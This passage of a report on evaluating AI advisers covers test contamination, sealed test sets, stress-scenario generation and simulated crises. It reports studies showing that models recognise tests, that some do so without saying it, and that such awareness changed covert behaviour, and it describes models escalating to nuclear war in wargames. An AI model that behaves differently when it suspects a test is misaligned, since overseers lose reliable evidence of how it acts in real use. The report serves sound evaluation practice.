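| Claude Opus 4.7 | −2.0 points | −2.3 points | −1.3 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −1.1 points | +5.5 points | +1.2 points |

Contamination would tend to produce positive numbers in the first two columns and negative ones in the third. The actual numbers are small and mixed, and Chen and colleagues conclude that contamination had little effect on their results.

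The first column is weak evidence because only about 34 questions were easy to find. A single answer in that group changes a model's accuracy by about three points, more than any of the three gaps. A question could also be missing from the first ten search results and still be in the training data.

The comparison by date is stronger, with nearly 500 new questions. But professional exams use similar problems year after year, so a model could do well on a new question because it had seen last year's version. An actuary could legitimately do the same, but a hospital that wants to know how its adviser handles unfamiliar situations should be wary of new cases that closely resemble old ones.

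#### Comparing events before and after the training cutoff

A model's training cutoff is the date of the latest data it was trained on. Evaluators often compare scores on test cases from before and after this date, and medical benchmarks have found clear differences. *LiveClin* (2026) reports that GPT-5 scored up to 45.0% on clinical cases from before its cutoff and nearly 10 points lower on later ones. In *LiveMedBench* (2026), 32 of 38 models scored lower on cases from after their cutoff than on the full set. The largest drop was about four points, but the full set included the later cases, which would have made the drops look smaller.

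*LiveMedBench* attributes this fall partly to contamination and partly to outdated knowledge, since a model trained before a treatment guideline changed may give the old advice. The later cases may also be harder.

Stable scores after the training cutoff are not conclusive evidence that a system had no prior knowledge of the test material. *Test of Time* (2025) shows that how researchers construct questions from the same source material strongly affects whether scores fall after the cutoff. Scores did not fall on questions that a language model wrote from papers known to be in the training data.

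The relevant date for an incident is when the first account of it became available, which may be months after the event. The model's stated training cutoff may also be misleading if the supplier later updated the model with newer data.

#### An older model as a comparison

Evaluators can separate contamination from a change in difficulty by giving the same cases to an older model whose training ended before any of the events. Suppose the hospital has 100 events from before the adviser's cutoff and 100 from after it:

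| | Correct on 100 events before the new model's cutoff | Correct on 100 events after it | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model | 85 | 70 | 15 points |
| Older model | 72 | 70 | 2 points |

The older model could not have seen either group, so its fall of 2 points suggests that the later cases were slightly harder. Subtracting it leaves an adjusted gap of 13 points, which looks like a substantial effect of prior exposure. But all four scores are uncertain. If the hospital treats them as independent, the 95% margin of error is

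1.96 × √[(0.85 × 0.15 + 0.70 × 0.30 + 0.72 × 0.28 + 0.70 × 0.30) ÷ 100] ≈ 0.17

or about 17 points. The true gap could plausibly be anywhere from −4 to 30 points, so the hospital has shown neither that exposure raised the score nor that it didn't. Halving the margin would take four times as many events.

The scores are not independent, because both models answered the same cases and many of the same ones were probably difficult for both. Suppose that, among the earlier events, only the new model was right on 18 and only the older model on 5. Among the later events, each model was right on 8 that the other got wrong. The totals are the same as before, but analyzing the differences case by case gives a margin of error of about 12 points. The plausible range is now 1 to 25 points, which just excludes zero. The hospital should therefore keep the result for every case as well as the totals.

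The adjustment assumes that anything else that changed between the two periods affected both models equally. This could be wrong if, for example, the new model had learned about a treatment that was common in the earlier period and then went out of use.

#### How pooling models can create a false effect

Pooling results from several models enlarges the sample, but it can create the appearance of contamination where there is none. Suppose model A is right 80% of the time and model B 50%, whether or not the events were in their training data. Model A has a recent cutoff, so it gives 90 of the 100 answers about events before the answering model's cutoff and 10 of the 100 about events after it. Model B is older and gives the rest. The pooled score is 77% before the cutoff and 53% after it, a fall of 24 points that results entirely from the mix of models.

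Roy and colleagues found this problem in their own work. They asked seven small language models to predict whether share prices would rise or fall between 2019 and 2024. Qwen-3B, which had a late training cutoff, supplied 23.5% of the forecasts for dates in the training period but 2.0% of those for later dates. The smallest GPT-2 model, which had an early cutoff, supplied 3.4% of the forecasts for the training period and 28.8% of the later ones. The models' usual accuracy differed by up to 30 percentage points, so the pooled comparison of the two sets of forecasts partly reflected which models had supplied each set.

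When the researchers compared each model only with itself, accuracy on dates before the cutoff was between 0.6 points lower and 4.7 points higher than on later dates. None of these gaps was distinguishable from zero. The first version of the paper had reported gaps of 20 to 35 points. The second version corrects them and withdraws the claim that filtering out contaminated forecasts improved investment returns.

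The same confusion affected membership inference, a more technical kind of test that uses the probabilities a model assigns to each token to estimate whether a text was in its training data. Researchers often rate such tests by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen item of one kind scores higher than a randomly chosen item of the other. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Roy and colleagues tested whether the scores could identify which of the seven models had a given date in their training period. The best methods reached an AUROC of 0.99, but after the researchers corrected for each model's usual score level, all five methods fell to between 0.49 and 0.54.

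The test still appeared to work on one model, with an AUROC of 0.93 when the researchers examined that model separately. They then restricted the test to texts dated within three months of the model's cutoff, which differ little except in whether the model could have seen them, and the AUROC fell to 0.38. The test had evidently been detecting gradual changes over time. An evaluator with enough incidents could make the same check by comparing those just before the cutoff with those just after it.

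#### Changing the case so that the answer changes

Evaluators can test for recall more directly by altering a case so that a different answer becomes right. In an altered version of the 1983 alarm, the satellites might report several hundred missiles and the radar might confirm them. A model that relies on the original story may still call it a false alarm. (The methods for altering cases belong with the generation of new scenarios.)

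Silvestri and colleagues applied a related idea to eight public datasets. They gave the models multiple-choice questions with five options, in which the model had to fill in hidden values or pick out a genuine row. They then asked matching questions about three altered versions of each dataset:

- one with made-up rows that kept the typical values of each column
- one in which they systematically exchanged the values within each column
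- one with codes in place of the names

By the paper's criterion, at least one model had prior knowledge of four of the eight datasets. Earlier tests, which asked models to reproduce the data word for word, had missed some of these. For example, the models reproduced none of the 250 rows tested from a well-known income dataset, yet all six models in the final comparison did better than guessing on the new questions about it.

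The criterion was lenient, since any result significantly above random guessing on the real data counted as contamination. On the *Titanic* data, the models also did fairly well with the made-up rows, so part of their advantage came from knowing what typical values look like. The drop in accuracy on the exchanged and coded versions is better evidence that they knew something about the original table. Silvestri and colleagues stress that their method can detect contamination but can't rule it out. They found none in a mushroom dataset that has been public since 1981, and they don't take this as proof that the models never saw it.

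Accuracy can also fall on altered cases because the alterations made them harder or less natural. The hospital could check this by altering some private incidents in the same way. If the adviser's accuracy falls by 25 points on altered famous accidents but by 5 on altered private incidents, prior exposure is the most likely explanation for most of the difference.

### Models that recognize a test

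Language models have become quite good at telling tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They asked each model up to five questions about every transcript, such as whether the exchange seemed to arise from a genuine need. The AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. In each of the three commercial model families, the newest model did best.

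A model probably notices less unprompted than when asked directly, so Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues treat these results as an upper limit. They acknowledge that the limit holds only if the models answer honestly, which they did not test.

Searching a model's reasoning for remarks about being tested can mislead in the other direction. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites results from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. When the institute asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. Yet the rate of unprompted remarks about being tested fell from 11.0% for Opus 4.5 to 2.3% for Opus 4.6. An evaluator who counted only those remarks would have concluded that the newer model was less aware of being tested.

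*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend). The evaluator considered its own results unreliable because the model so often remarked that it was being tested.

It is less clear how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites one study in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models acted covertly. In another study, of open-weight models, the same kind of intervention had at most small effects on their answers. A model that advises on escalating care may have less to gain from behaving differently in tests than a model in an alignment test does. The more mundane risk is that it becomes more cautious in tests, and so catches deteriorating patients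 that it would miss on the ward.

The hospital can reduce this risk by giving test cases the same format as real records, including abbreviations and missing values, and by mixing them with uneventful cases. It can then ask the adviser's underlying model which records came from the test, and publish the AUROC of its answers beside the main results. The test cases and real records should contain text from the same sources. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues found that transcripts written by Claude models looked more like real use to every model they asked, and that the identity of the writer explained 11.25% of the variation in scores for real-use transcripts. If one model wrote the test cases and another wrote the ward notes, the comparison might measure the difference in style.

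### Keeping a test set sealed

No probe can rule out prior exposure, so prevention matters more than detection. One way to prevent exposure is to use a sealed test set, a set of cases that evaluators keep from the system and its developers until the evaluation. The hospital could give its cases to an outside custodian with no stake in the result, such as a university department. The supplier would deliver a fixed version of the adviser, and the custodian would run it and log everyone who opens the cases.

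If the adviser runs on the supplier's servers, the first run sends every case to the supplier. The custodian should either run the adviser on an isolated machine or have a contract that forbids the supplier from keeping or reading the cases. Otherwise, the hospital should assume that the test set is no longer sealed after one use.

#### How repeated use wears out a hidden set

A hidden set loses value with use even if nobody leaks a case. Suppose an adviser's true accuracy is 80%, and its developers submit 50 versions that are equally good but make different mistakes. On a hidden set of 100 cases, the scores will vary by several points through luck. The developers will choose the version with the highest score, which will typically be about 88%. Real versions of the same system share many of their mistakes, so the inflation would usually be smaller.

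In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) showed how strong this effect can be and proposed a remedy. They generated 20,000 artificial records, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random yes-or-no label. Half served as training data and half as the hidden set, or holdout. The attributes had no connection with the labels, so no model could predict the labels of new records correctly more than 50% of the time.

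A simulated analyst then looked for attributes that correlated with the label in the training data, kept only those that correlated in the same direction in the holdout, and combined 500 of them to predict the label. The combination was right on more than 63% of the holdout records, although its true accuracy was 50%. The selected attributes matched the holdout by chance, and combining many of these small chance correlations inflated the measured accuracy.

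Thresholdout, a method from Dwork and colleagues, remedies this by revealing less about the holdout. A program compares each result on the training data with the result on the holdout. If the two are close, the analyst learns only that they agree. If they differ, the analyst receives a figure with random noise added, which uses part of a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, the program stops giving answers. In the experiment with random data, this method prevented the false 63% result.

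Even a pass-or-fail result gives developers some information about the test events. After *k* such results, the developers could have reacted to at most 2*ᵏ* different sequences of passes and fails. Dwork and colleagues show that the guaranteed limit on the chance of a misleading result can grow by the same factor. Suppose a version that should fail has a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing by luck. After ten earlier pass-or-fail results, the limit is 1,024 in 10,000, or about 10%. The actual risk is probably much lower, but the hospital can no longer rely on the original figure.

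Thresholdout needs large samples drawn at random from one population, so a hospital with 80 hidden incidents can't use it directly. The hospital can apply the same principle by fixing the number of attempts in advance and giving the supplier one overall result per version, with no comments on individual cases. The safest choice is to use the sealed set once, for the final decision, and give the developers a separate practice set. Withholding comments on the sealed set removes the kind of feedback that helped Hawk's developers improve it, but comments on the practice set can replace it.

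#### Secrecy and outside scrutiny

Keeping test cases secret also hides the evaluators' own mistakes. Outsiders can't tell whether a secret case reveals its outcome or has a poor reference answer. The critics of the ChatGPT Health study had its 60 cases, so they could rerun them in another format. Roy and colleagues found the errors in their first version when peer review prompted them to audit their experimental files.

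The hospital can open most of its work to inspection without exposing the test cases. It can publish the selection rule, the grading instructions and a few example cases that it won't use in the test. Reviewers who sign a confidentiality agreement can read the rest. The hospital can also publish a digital fingerprint of the sealed file before the test, so that anyone who later sees the file can check that nobody changed it. After the final evaluation, it can release the whole set if patient confidentiality allows. This lets others criticize the result properly, but the cases may then enter later models' training data, so the next evaluation will need new ones.

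#### New incidents are fresh but few

Incidents that happened after the adviser's cutoff, and that its developers have never heard of, are the best protection against most routes of prior exposure, but there are never many of them. Suppose the hospital has had 12 suitable incidents since the cutoff and the adviser handles 10 correctly. Its score is 83%, but its true accuracy on such incidents could plausibly be from 52% to 98%. If 20 hospitals each contributed 12 incidents and the score stayed the same, the range would narrow to roughly 78% to 88%. However, the hospitals would have to agree on how to select and grade the cases, and their patients might differ.

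New incidents also go out of date, because the supplier may replace the underlying model with one whose training cutoff is later than all of them. An investigation can take months, and an account of the event may be published before it ends. The custodian should therefore copy the original chart as soon as the incident meets the selection rule, and build the case from that copy.

The hospital can still use its older and more famous cases if it reports them separately. Prior exposure makes success on them hard to interpret, but failures are still informative. If the adviser recommends carrying on in a case whose outcome its training data probably described, the developers have found a fault worth repairing.

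## Generating rare and high-stress scenarios

The hospital expects about 100 decisions a year about patients who deteriorate rapidly while their data conflict. Few of these decisions will lead to an incident report, and even fewer will occur after the adviser's training cutoff. To test the adviser on more than a handful of such patients, the evaluators have to invent cases.

A stress scenario is one made hard by rarity, time pressure, heavy workload, or missing or contradictory information. Evaluators can create one by changing a single detail of a real incident, or they can have software generate an entire scenario. Scenarios close to a real incident are easier to believe but mostly repeat what has already gone wrong. Moving further from the record can expose new failures, but the resulting scenarios are more likely to describe something that could never happen.

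### Changing one factor in a real incident

The evaluators start from a finished test case, such as the 71-year-old at 02:00. They choose one factor and change it together with everything that depends on it. A clinician checks that the new case is still medically plausible, and the panel sets a new reference answer without seeing the old one. The evaluators then compare the adviser's recommendations for the two versions.

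| Change to the case | What has to change with it | What should happen to the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure at 01:30 is 88/50 | He is drowsy and his hands are cold | It should become more urgent |
| He takes a beta-blocker, a drug that slows the heart | The drug is on his medication list and his pulse is 86 | It should stay as cautious, because the drug hides a warning sign |
| He is in bed 12 instead of bed 4 | Nothing | It should stay the same |

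If changing the bed number changes the advice, the advice is unstable. If the advice stays the same when the blood pressure collapses, the adviser is probably relying on something else, such as a remembered story. The altered version of the 1983 missile alarm tests for this second problem.

Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, compared the US and international editions of BMJ Best Practice, a reference work for clinicians. They turned 731 differences between the editions into pairs of cases that differed in the country where the patient fell ill. Seven Gemini models, working without a guideline or web search, scored on average 11.1 percentage points higher on the US versions. Only the international cases could show that the models sometimes used local terms, such as 999 for an ambulance, while applying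 criteria more typical of the US.

Altering one factor at a time misses failures that occur only when two or more unusual conditions coincide. Ten factors with one alternative value each allow ten single changes, but 45 pairs of changes and 1,024 combinations in all. The variants also share the original case's particular features. Fifty versions of this patient's night all concern a man recovering from bowel surgery, so they provide little evidence about how the system would perform for a young woman with asthma.

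### Hazard analysis and expert interviews

Hazard analysis starts from the work instead of a past accident. Evaluators draw the steps from the patient to the decision and ask what could go wrong at each one. On the ward, a nurse takes a reading and types it in, the adviser processes the record and displays a recommendation, the nurse decides, and a doctor answers the phone. HAZOP, a method from the chemical industry, adds a fixed list of prompts, such as "none", "late" and "wrong". Applying these three prompts to the six steps gives 18 questions. For example, "late" at the typing step leads to a scenario in which the nurse took a reading at 02:00 but entered it at 03:15, and "none" at the last step leads to one in which the surgeon is in the operating theatre and can't answer.

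Experts then fill in the circumstances. A good interview question is what would have turned a near miss into a disaster, because experts often name a second condition that was absent at the time.

*AIRHILT* (Garib, Kambhampaty et al., 2025) presents a test environment for software that warns pilots and air traffic controllers of conflicts. In normal radio traffic, the controller gives an instruction, the pilot repeats it, and the controller listens for mistakes before the pilot acts. In one *AIRHILT* scenario, the controller clears an arriving aircraft to land on runway 01, but the pilot reads back runway 19. The controller replies "roger" and later clears another aircraft to take off from runway 01. In other scenarios, a pilot never hears that the controller has cancelled a take-off, or accepts a clearance that the controller addressed to the wrong aircraft.

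The environment has six families of scenarios, three on the ground (overlapping use of a runway, vehicles on the runway, and wildlife on it) and three in the air (converging flight paths, emergencies, and aircraft that do not transmit their position). Mechanical failures are out of scope, so a perfect score would not show how the software responds to one.

A step-by-step analysis can miss conflicts between parts that each work as designed. Garib and colleagues cite the mid-air collision over Überlingen, Germany, where the controller's instructions conflicted with those of the onboard collision-avoidance system. Pilots must now follow the onboard system in such cases. A hospital that already uses an early-warning score should likewise write test cases in which the score and the new AI adviser disagree.

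Expert review is the usual safeguard against implausible scenarios, but reviewers may approve scenarios without checking them. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a way to test whether they do. Its researchers built risk scenarios from historical frequencies, case studies and incident reports, and had a specialist review each one in full. For one cybersecurity reviewer, they falsified three of the 12 probabilities he had to estimate, along with the reasons given for them. The hospital could do the same by planting an impossible laboratory value in three of 12 cases. If the reviewer accepts all three, approval of the other nine is weak evidence that they are plausible.

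Hazard analysis can produce situations that no record contains, but only those that the people in the room can imagine.

### Sampling from a statistical model of recorded encounters

With enough records, evaluators can fit a statistical model to them and draw new cases from it. For a ward, the model would describe patients' condition at the start of the night and how their readings change from hour to hour. The evaluators generate thousands of simulated nights, run the adviser on each and look for failures. Developers of aircraft collision-avoidance systems have long done this with models of how aircraft encounter each other in flight.

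Sampling from an accurate model, like operational testing, is a good way to estimate a failure rate but an inefficient way to find rare failures. An adviser that fails once in 10,000 decisions has about a 10% chance of failing at least once in 1,000 sampled cases. Evaluators would need about 30,000 cases for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. They may be able to run that many cases through the adviser alone, but they cannot ask nurses to judge 30,000 patients. Evaluators can instead sample dangerous cases more often than they occur, provided they later correct for this with importance weights.

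The model can also make errors that matter most for rare cases. Suppose 2% of patients have a pulse above 120 and 1% have dangerously low blood pressure. A model that draws the two readings independently will give both signs to 0.02% of its patients. But the same illnesses cause both, so perhaps half of the patients with low blood pressure also have a fast pulse. The true share would then be 0.5%, 25 times as high. The model would rarely generate the patients who most need help, even though each reading would look realistic on its own.

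Zhao and colleagues show how much well-targeted cases can reduce the testing needed to find a single fault. If a randomly drawn real case triggers the fault with probability *q*, the chance that *t* such cases all miss it is (1 − *q*)*ᵗ*. For specially generated cases that each trigger it with probability *d*, the chance is (1 − *d*)*ᵗ*. If *q* is 1 in 10,000 and *d* is 1 in 100, the chance of missing the fault after 500 tests is 95% with random cases and less than 1% with generated ones. The advantage disappears if *d* is smaller than *q*, which happens when evaluators target the wrong part of the operating range.

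### Searching for failures

A search program can direct scenario generation toward high-stress cases. The best-known method is adaptive stress testing, which Ritchie Lee and his colleagues introduced in 2015 and describe at length in *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018). They applied it to prototypes of ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system then under development at the US Federal Aviation Administration. ACAS X is a decision-support system because it tells pilots how to avoid another aircraft and the pilots carry out the manoeuvre. The method was applied to automated cars later.

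The procedure has five steps:

1. Define the failure. For ACAS X it was a near mid-air collision, which *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) defines as two aircraft passing within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally.
2. Build a simulator that contains the system, its surroundings and the person who receives the advice. The ACAS X simulator included models of the sensors, the aircraft and the pilots.
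3. Give a probability to each disturbance, such as a sensor error or an unexpected turn by the other aircraft.
4. Let the search program choose the disturbances at every moment of a run and score the result. It repeats this many times, returning to promising beginnings but also trying ones it has neglected.
5. Replay the run with the highest score and find out why the system failed.

#### The search objective

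The program looks for the most probable way to reach a failure. In symbols, it maximizes

p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × … × p(xₙ | sₙ), provided that the run ends in a failure

where *s* is the state of the simulation at each moment and p(x | s) is the probability of disturbance *x* in that state. To turn this into a score, Lee and colleagues reward three things:

- at each step, the program receives log p(x | s), which is more negative for less probable disturbances
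- if the run ends in a failure, it receives a fixed bonus, *R*
- if the run ends safely, it loses *d*, the distance by which the system avoided the failure

Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so among runs that end in failure, the most probable scores highest. The program uses the penalty *d* to identify the safe runs that came closest to failing, which can greatly speed up the search.

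For the hospital's adviser, the failure would be a dangerous omission. Suppose the adviser recommends escalation when its risk score exceeds 50. If a patient needed escalation and the score reached 58, the adviser avoided the failure by 8 points. With a bonus of 100 and invented probabilities, three simulated nights might compare like this:

| Simulated night | Probability of these disturbances | Outcome | Score without likelihood | Score with likelihood |
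|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff miss two sets of readings and a blood result is late | 1 in 500 | Dangerous omission | 100 | 93.8 |
| Three unrelated errors put three other patients' results into the chart within a minute | 1 in a billion | Dangerous omission | 100 | 79.3 |
| An ordinary night | 3 in 10 | The adviser recommends escalation, with a risk score of 58 | −8 | −9.2 |

Without the likelihood term, the two failures have the same score, and the program may return the absurd one just because it found that one first. Lee and colleagues note that failures can almost always be reached, for example by having an oncoming car swerve into the lane at the last moment. No driver could avoid that crash, so it doesn't help anyone improve the car. On a ward, the equivalent would be a patient whose heart stops without warning a minute after a normal review.

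The bonus has to be large. Without it, the billion-to-one failure would score −20.7, lower than the ordinary night without a failure, and a search that had found only those two nights would return the safe one.

The likelihood term also steers the search away from faults that would rarely matter in use, but only to the extent that the probabilities are accurate. Lee and colleagues assume that disturbances at different times are independent, given the state of the simulation. On a ward, a nurse who is too busy to take readings at midnight is probably still too busy at one. Unless the simulation state includes how busy she is, the simulator will greatly underestimate the chance of two missed readings in a row, and the search will give too little weight to one of the most realistic failures.

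#### What the search finds and misses

The method works without access to the system's internals. Lee and colleagues had ACAS X only as a compiled program and could not see its internal state. Their search therefore chose the seeds of the simulator's random-number generator, since the same sequence of seeds always reproduces the same run. An adviser that runs on a language model may give different advice on the same chart, so the same seeds might not reproduce the same run. The hospital would have to fix the model's random choices too, or simulate each night several times.

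A later application, *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020), found faults in software that predicts an aircraft's path. In one failure, the predicted arc of a turn continued about 3 nautical miles past the waypoint where it should have ended.

Evaluators can also search for cases where a new system fails and an older one does not. To do this, Lee and colleagues ran two simulators in parallel and compared ACAS X with TCAS, the system it was to replace. The hospital could compare version 3.2 of its adviser with version 3.1, or a simulated nurse who has the adviser with one who doesn't. With the second comparison, the hospital would be searching directly for patients whom the adviser makes worse off.

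The search can miss failures, so an empty result does not prove that the system has none. The method also does not account for severity. Once it finds a failure, it continues searching for more probable versions of it, even if a rarer failure would kill more people. Repeated searches may return many versions of the same fault, so someone has to sort the results before counting them. The hospital's largest obstacle is still the lack of a reliable simulator of patients and nurses.

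### Writing cases with language models

Language models can write cases without a simulator. They can produce any amount of fluent text, so the hard part is checking which cases are possible and whether their reference answers are right.

#### From guidelines to 32,653 scenarios

Bergamaschi and colleagues, most of them at Google Research, built their cases from 436 articles in BMJ Best Practice. A Gemini model converted each article into structured records: possible diagnoses, tests, complications, and a decision tree for treatment. Software and further model calls checked these records against the article and corrected them. The model then wrote two to four patient cases for each item or path through a tree, including standard, atypical, borderline and high-risk versions. Some patients seem at first to have one disease but turn out to have another, and others have a complication that begins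 with subtle signs.

Each case then went through several automated checks. Rule-based checks detected missing fields and removed phrases that could reveal the source, such as the code of a British guideline. A language model compared the case with the extracted record and then with the original article to find unsupported claims and hints at the answer. If a case failed, the model tried again, up to five times. This produced 32,653 validated scenarios, of which 32,621 passed without warnings. The researchers drew 3,200 of them for their main test, on which unaided Gemini models followed the guidance in 71.6% to 83.1% of cases.

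"Validated" here means the cases passed automated checks. Specialist clinicians did not write or audit them individually, and Bergamaschi and colleagues report occasional ambiguities about the setting and rare errors in the decision trees. Gemini models extracted the guidance, wrote the cases, graded the answers and were themselves tested. If they misinterpret a guideline in the same way, the error could go unnoticed at every stage.

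The checks on the extracted records delete any drug, test or complication that the guideline article does not mention, even if it is medically correct. This keeps the reference answers faithful to the source, but it also limits coverage of rare events by confining the test to situations that the guideline's editors foresaw. A sepsis guideline is unlikely to mention a late blood result or another patient's reading entered in the wrong chart.

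Nine primary care physicians wrote plans for 200 of the scenarios, then saw AI recommendations and could revise their plans. The share of plans that followed the guidance rose from 50.5% to 70.0%. Part of the gain may have come from taking a second look, since the study had no comparison group that revised its plans without AI. More than half of the cases came from hospital or specialist care, outside these physicians' usual work.

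#### Closed-loop verification in PSEBench

*PSEBench* (Han, Young and colleagues, 2026) keeps its cases closer to real incidents. It tests whether an AI system can tell which incidents Minnesota requires hospitals to report. A language model first drafted "clause cards", and people audited them. Each card lists the conditions that make an event reportable or not under one part of the policy. The cases take their settings, equipment and style from real incident reports from Japan.

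The generation of a case then runs in a loop:

1. A language model fills in the card with concrete facts, using the Japanese report as a setting.
2. A verifier checks that these facts meet the card's conditions, and sends them back if they don't.
3. A second model call turns the facts into a story.
4. Another call extracts the facts from the story, without relying on the original list.
5. A verifier compares the two lists and rejects the story if a fact has disappeared or changed.

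The fourth step catches an error that a reader could miss. Suppose the card requires a serious injury and the story mentions "a small cut". The story is fluent and believable, but the minor injury changes the correct verdict, so the label is now wrong.

The loop accepted 94.7% of ordinary cases, 89.5% of cases with missing information and 93.5% of cases with an unclear policy, for a total of 5,074. Two patient-safety experts then reviewed 90 cases together. They agreed with the intended answer in 28 of 30 ordinary cases, 29 of 30 with missing information and all 30 with an unclear policy. If two disagreements in 30 is typical, about 230 of the 3,455 ordinary cases have a wrong reference answer, but a sample of 30 is too small to estimate this reliably.

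The difficult variants revealed weaknesses that the overall score did not show. GPT-5 reached the right verdict in 90.2% of all cases but scored only 12.8 out of 100 at recognizing the unclear ones. GPT-5.5 scored 94.6% and 79.7 on the same two measures. Unclear cases made up only about 5% of the benchmark, so a model could give a confident answer to almost all of them and still get a high overall score.

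#### How many generated scenarios are usable

The quality of generated scenarios varies widely without a source text or a verification loop. Morozumi and Hayashi (2025), in *From Output to Process*, asked 23 language models to list risks for a real AI system that had matched 28 people for an exchange between city and countryside. Each model wrote 25 scenarios on each of three occasions, for a total of 1,725. An expert classified each scenario as a hit (it matched an incident that had happened in the project), otherwise plausible, or unusable.

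| Model | Matched a real incident | Unusable |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick Turbo | 58.2% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.0% | 8.0% |
| GPT-4o | 16.0% | 33.3% |
| o4-mini | 9.3% | 50.7% |
| Average of all 23 models | 36% | 16% |

The expert rejected scenarios that contradicted the system's description, were too abstract to act on, or fell outside the system's scope. One rejected scenario described the system recommending a closed venue, but the actual system did not recommend venues. Morozumi and Hayashi found no meaningful correlation between the hit rate and the variety or complexity of the scenarios' language.

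All of these models are now old, so the ranking matters less than the method. A single expert made the judgments and gave almost the same ratings three months later, which shows that the ratings were consistent but not that they were correct. The hit rate also favours familiar problems, because a scenario can only be a hit if the event has already happened, and ten scenarios about the same incident count as ten hits. The roughly 48% of scenarios that were plausible but matched no incident may be the most useful for finding rare failures.

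Some projects deliberately discourage unusual scenarios. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026) used a language model to write 8,356 risk scenarios for 2,078 job tasks, and limited it to five per task to avoid highly speculative cases. That limit is reasonable for a survey of common risks, but a hospital that wants rare cases should ask for many more scenarios than it needs, reject the impossible ones and keep the unusual ones.

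### Adding stress to a case

Evaluators can add stress to an ordinary case without changing the patient's medical condition. They should run each case with and without the added stress, so that any difference in the results comes from the stress.

| Stress | How to add it | What to keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | The only doctor on duty goes into surgery in 5 minutes, instead of 30 | The patient's chart |
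| Simultaneous alarms | Alarms sound for three other patients during the review | The chart and the adviser's recommendation |
| Stale data | The last blood-pressure reading is from 20:30 instead of 01:30 | The patient's true condition |
| Conflicting data | The chart contains a low reading and a normal one that belongs to a neighbour | The patient's true condition |
| Fatigue | Nurses judge some cases at the start of a night shift and others at the end | The average difficulty of the cases |

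Stale and conflicting data can mislead both the adviser and the nurse, so both should be included in tests of the adviser alone and in joint tests. Alarms and fatigue mainly affect the nurse. Testing a nurse at six in the morning would be better than asking a rested nurse to imagine being tired. Half of the nurses should get the first set of cases at the start of the shift, and the other half should get it at the end, in case one set is easier.

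Where possible, evaluators should base the amount of stress on the ward's own records. If logs show that three alarms at once is a bad night and six has happened twice in a year, they can test both and report the results separately. Twenty alarms at once would be unrealistic. The panel also has to reconsider its reference answers. Taking a blood pressure before calling the doctor is sensible if the doctor is available for another half-hour, but with five minutes left, the panel may accept only an immediate call.

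Bergamaschi and colleagues tested the effect of outdated information using 630 cases they wrote around recent changes in medical guidance. When given no guideline, the models followed the new guidance 70.9% of the time on average. They did 15.0 percentage points better with the updated guideline, but every model did worse with the outdated one than with none. An adviser that looks up hospital policies could fail in the same way if someone forgets to remove an old version.

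Stress can also come from delays inside the system. Garib and colleagues tested a demonstration assistant on overlapping runway use. They ran each type of conflict ten times, with random levels of radio noise and visibility. The assistant gave its first warning an average of 7.7 seconds after the conflict began, and transcribing a radio message took an average of 5.9 seconds. A test that supplied finished transcripts would have hidden the transcription delay, which could determine whether a pilot has time to stop. The researchers have not yet studied how pilots and controllers respond to the warnings.

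### Deadlines in simulated nuclear crises

Adding a deadline to an AI system's instructions can change its recommendations. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 crisis games. Nine games were open-ended, with a maximum of 40 turns, and in the other 12 the scenario set an explicit deadline. On each turn, both players simultaneously chose from a list of actions ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne assigned numbers to these actions for his analysis, but the models saw only verbal descriptions. Tactical nuclear use began at 450, threats of a strategic strike began at 850, and full strategic war was 1,000.

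GPT-5.2 changed the most:

| GPT-5.2 | Open-ended games | Games with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Wins against the other two models | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Median of the highest level it reached | 175 | 900 |

By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4 won all six open-ended games but only two of six with a deadline, although its highest level of escalation stayed around 850. An evaluator who ran only open-ended games would have thought GPT-5.2 passive, perhaps too passive. Payne concludes that safety tests should vary the time frame as well as the scenario and the opponent.

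Two of GPT-5.2's games reached full strategic war because of simulated accidents. The game occasionally replaced a player's action with a more extreme one to represent accidents and miscommunication. GPT-5.2 had chosen levels 950 and 725, and the game raised both to 1,000, the level for full strategic war. It would be wrong to report either choice as a decision to start an all-out war, though 725 already stood for an expanded nuclear campaign.

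The evidence that deadlines caused the change is suggestive, but a split of wins as uneven as 0 of 4 and 6 of 8, in either direction, would occur about 6% of the time even if deadlines made no difference. Payne also acknowledges that the deadlines were part of the scenarios, so their effect can't be fully separated from the rest of the story. A cleaner experiment would use one scenario, add or remove only the sentence about the deadline, and repeat each version many times.

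Even a clean result might not predict how a model would advise a real government. The models in these games played leaders with assigned personalities and had to act on every turn. They were not asked to give an official a balanced view of the options, and no official could stop their choices from taking effect. None of them chose any of the eight listed concessions, even when losing. This could reflect a dangerous tendency in the models, or merely the design of the game, which one side had to win. A model may also have treated the exercise as fiction.

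The games are still useful for finding factors worth testing. To learn whether a factor affects advice, evaluators would have the same models advise experienced officials, who would make the decisions, and give the models realistic briefings. The hospital can run a small version of this test by adding "the surgeon leaves in five minutes" to 50 existing cases and counting how often the recommendation changes for no medical reason.

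### Checking a simulator against real use

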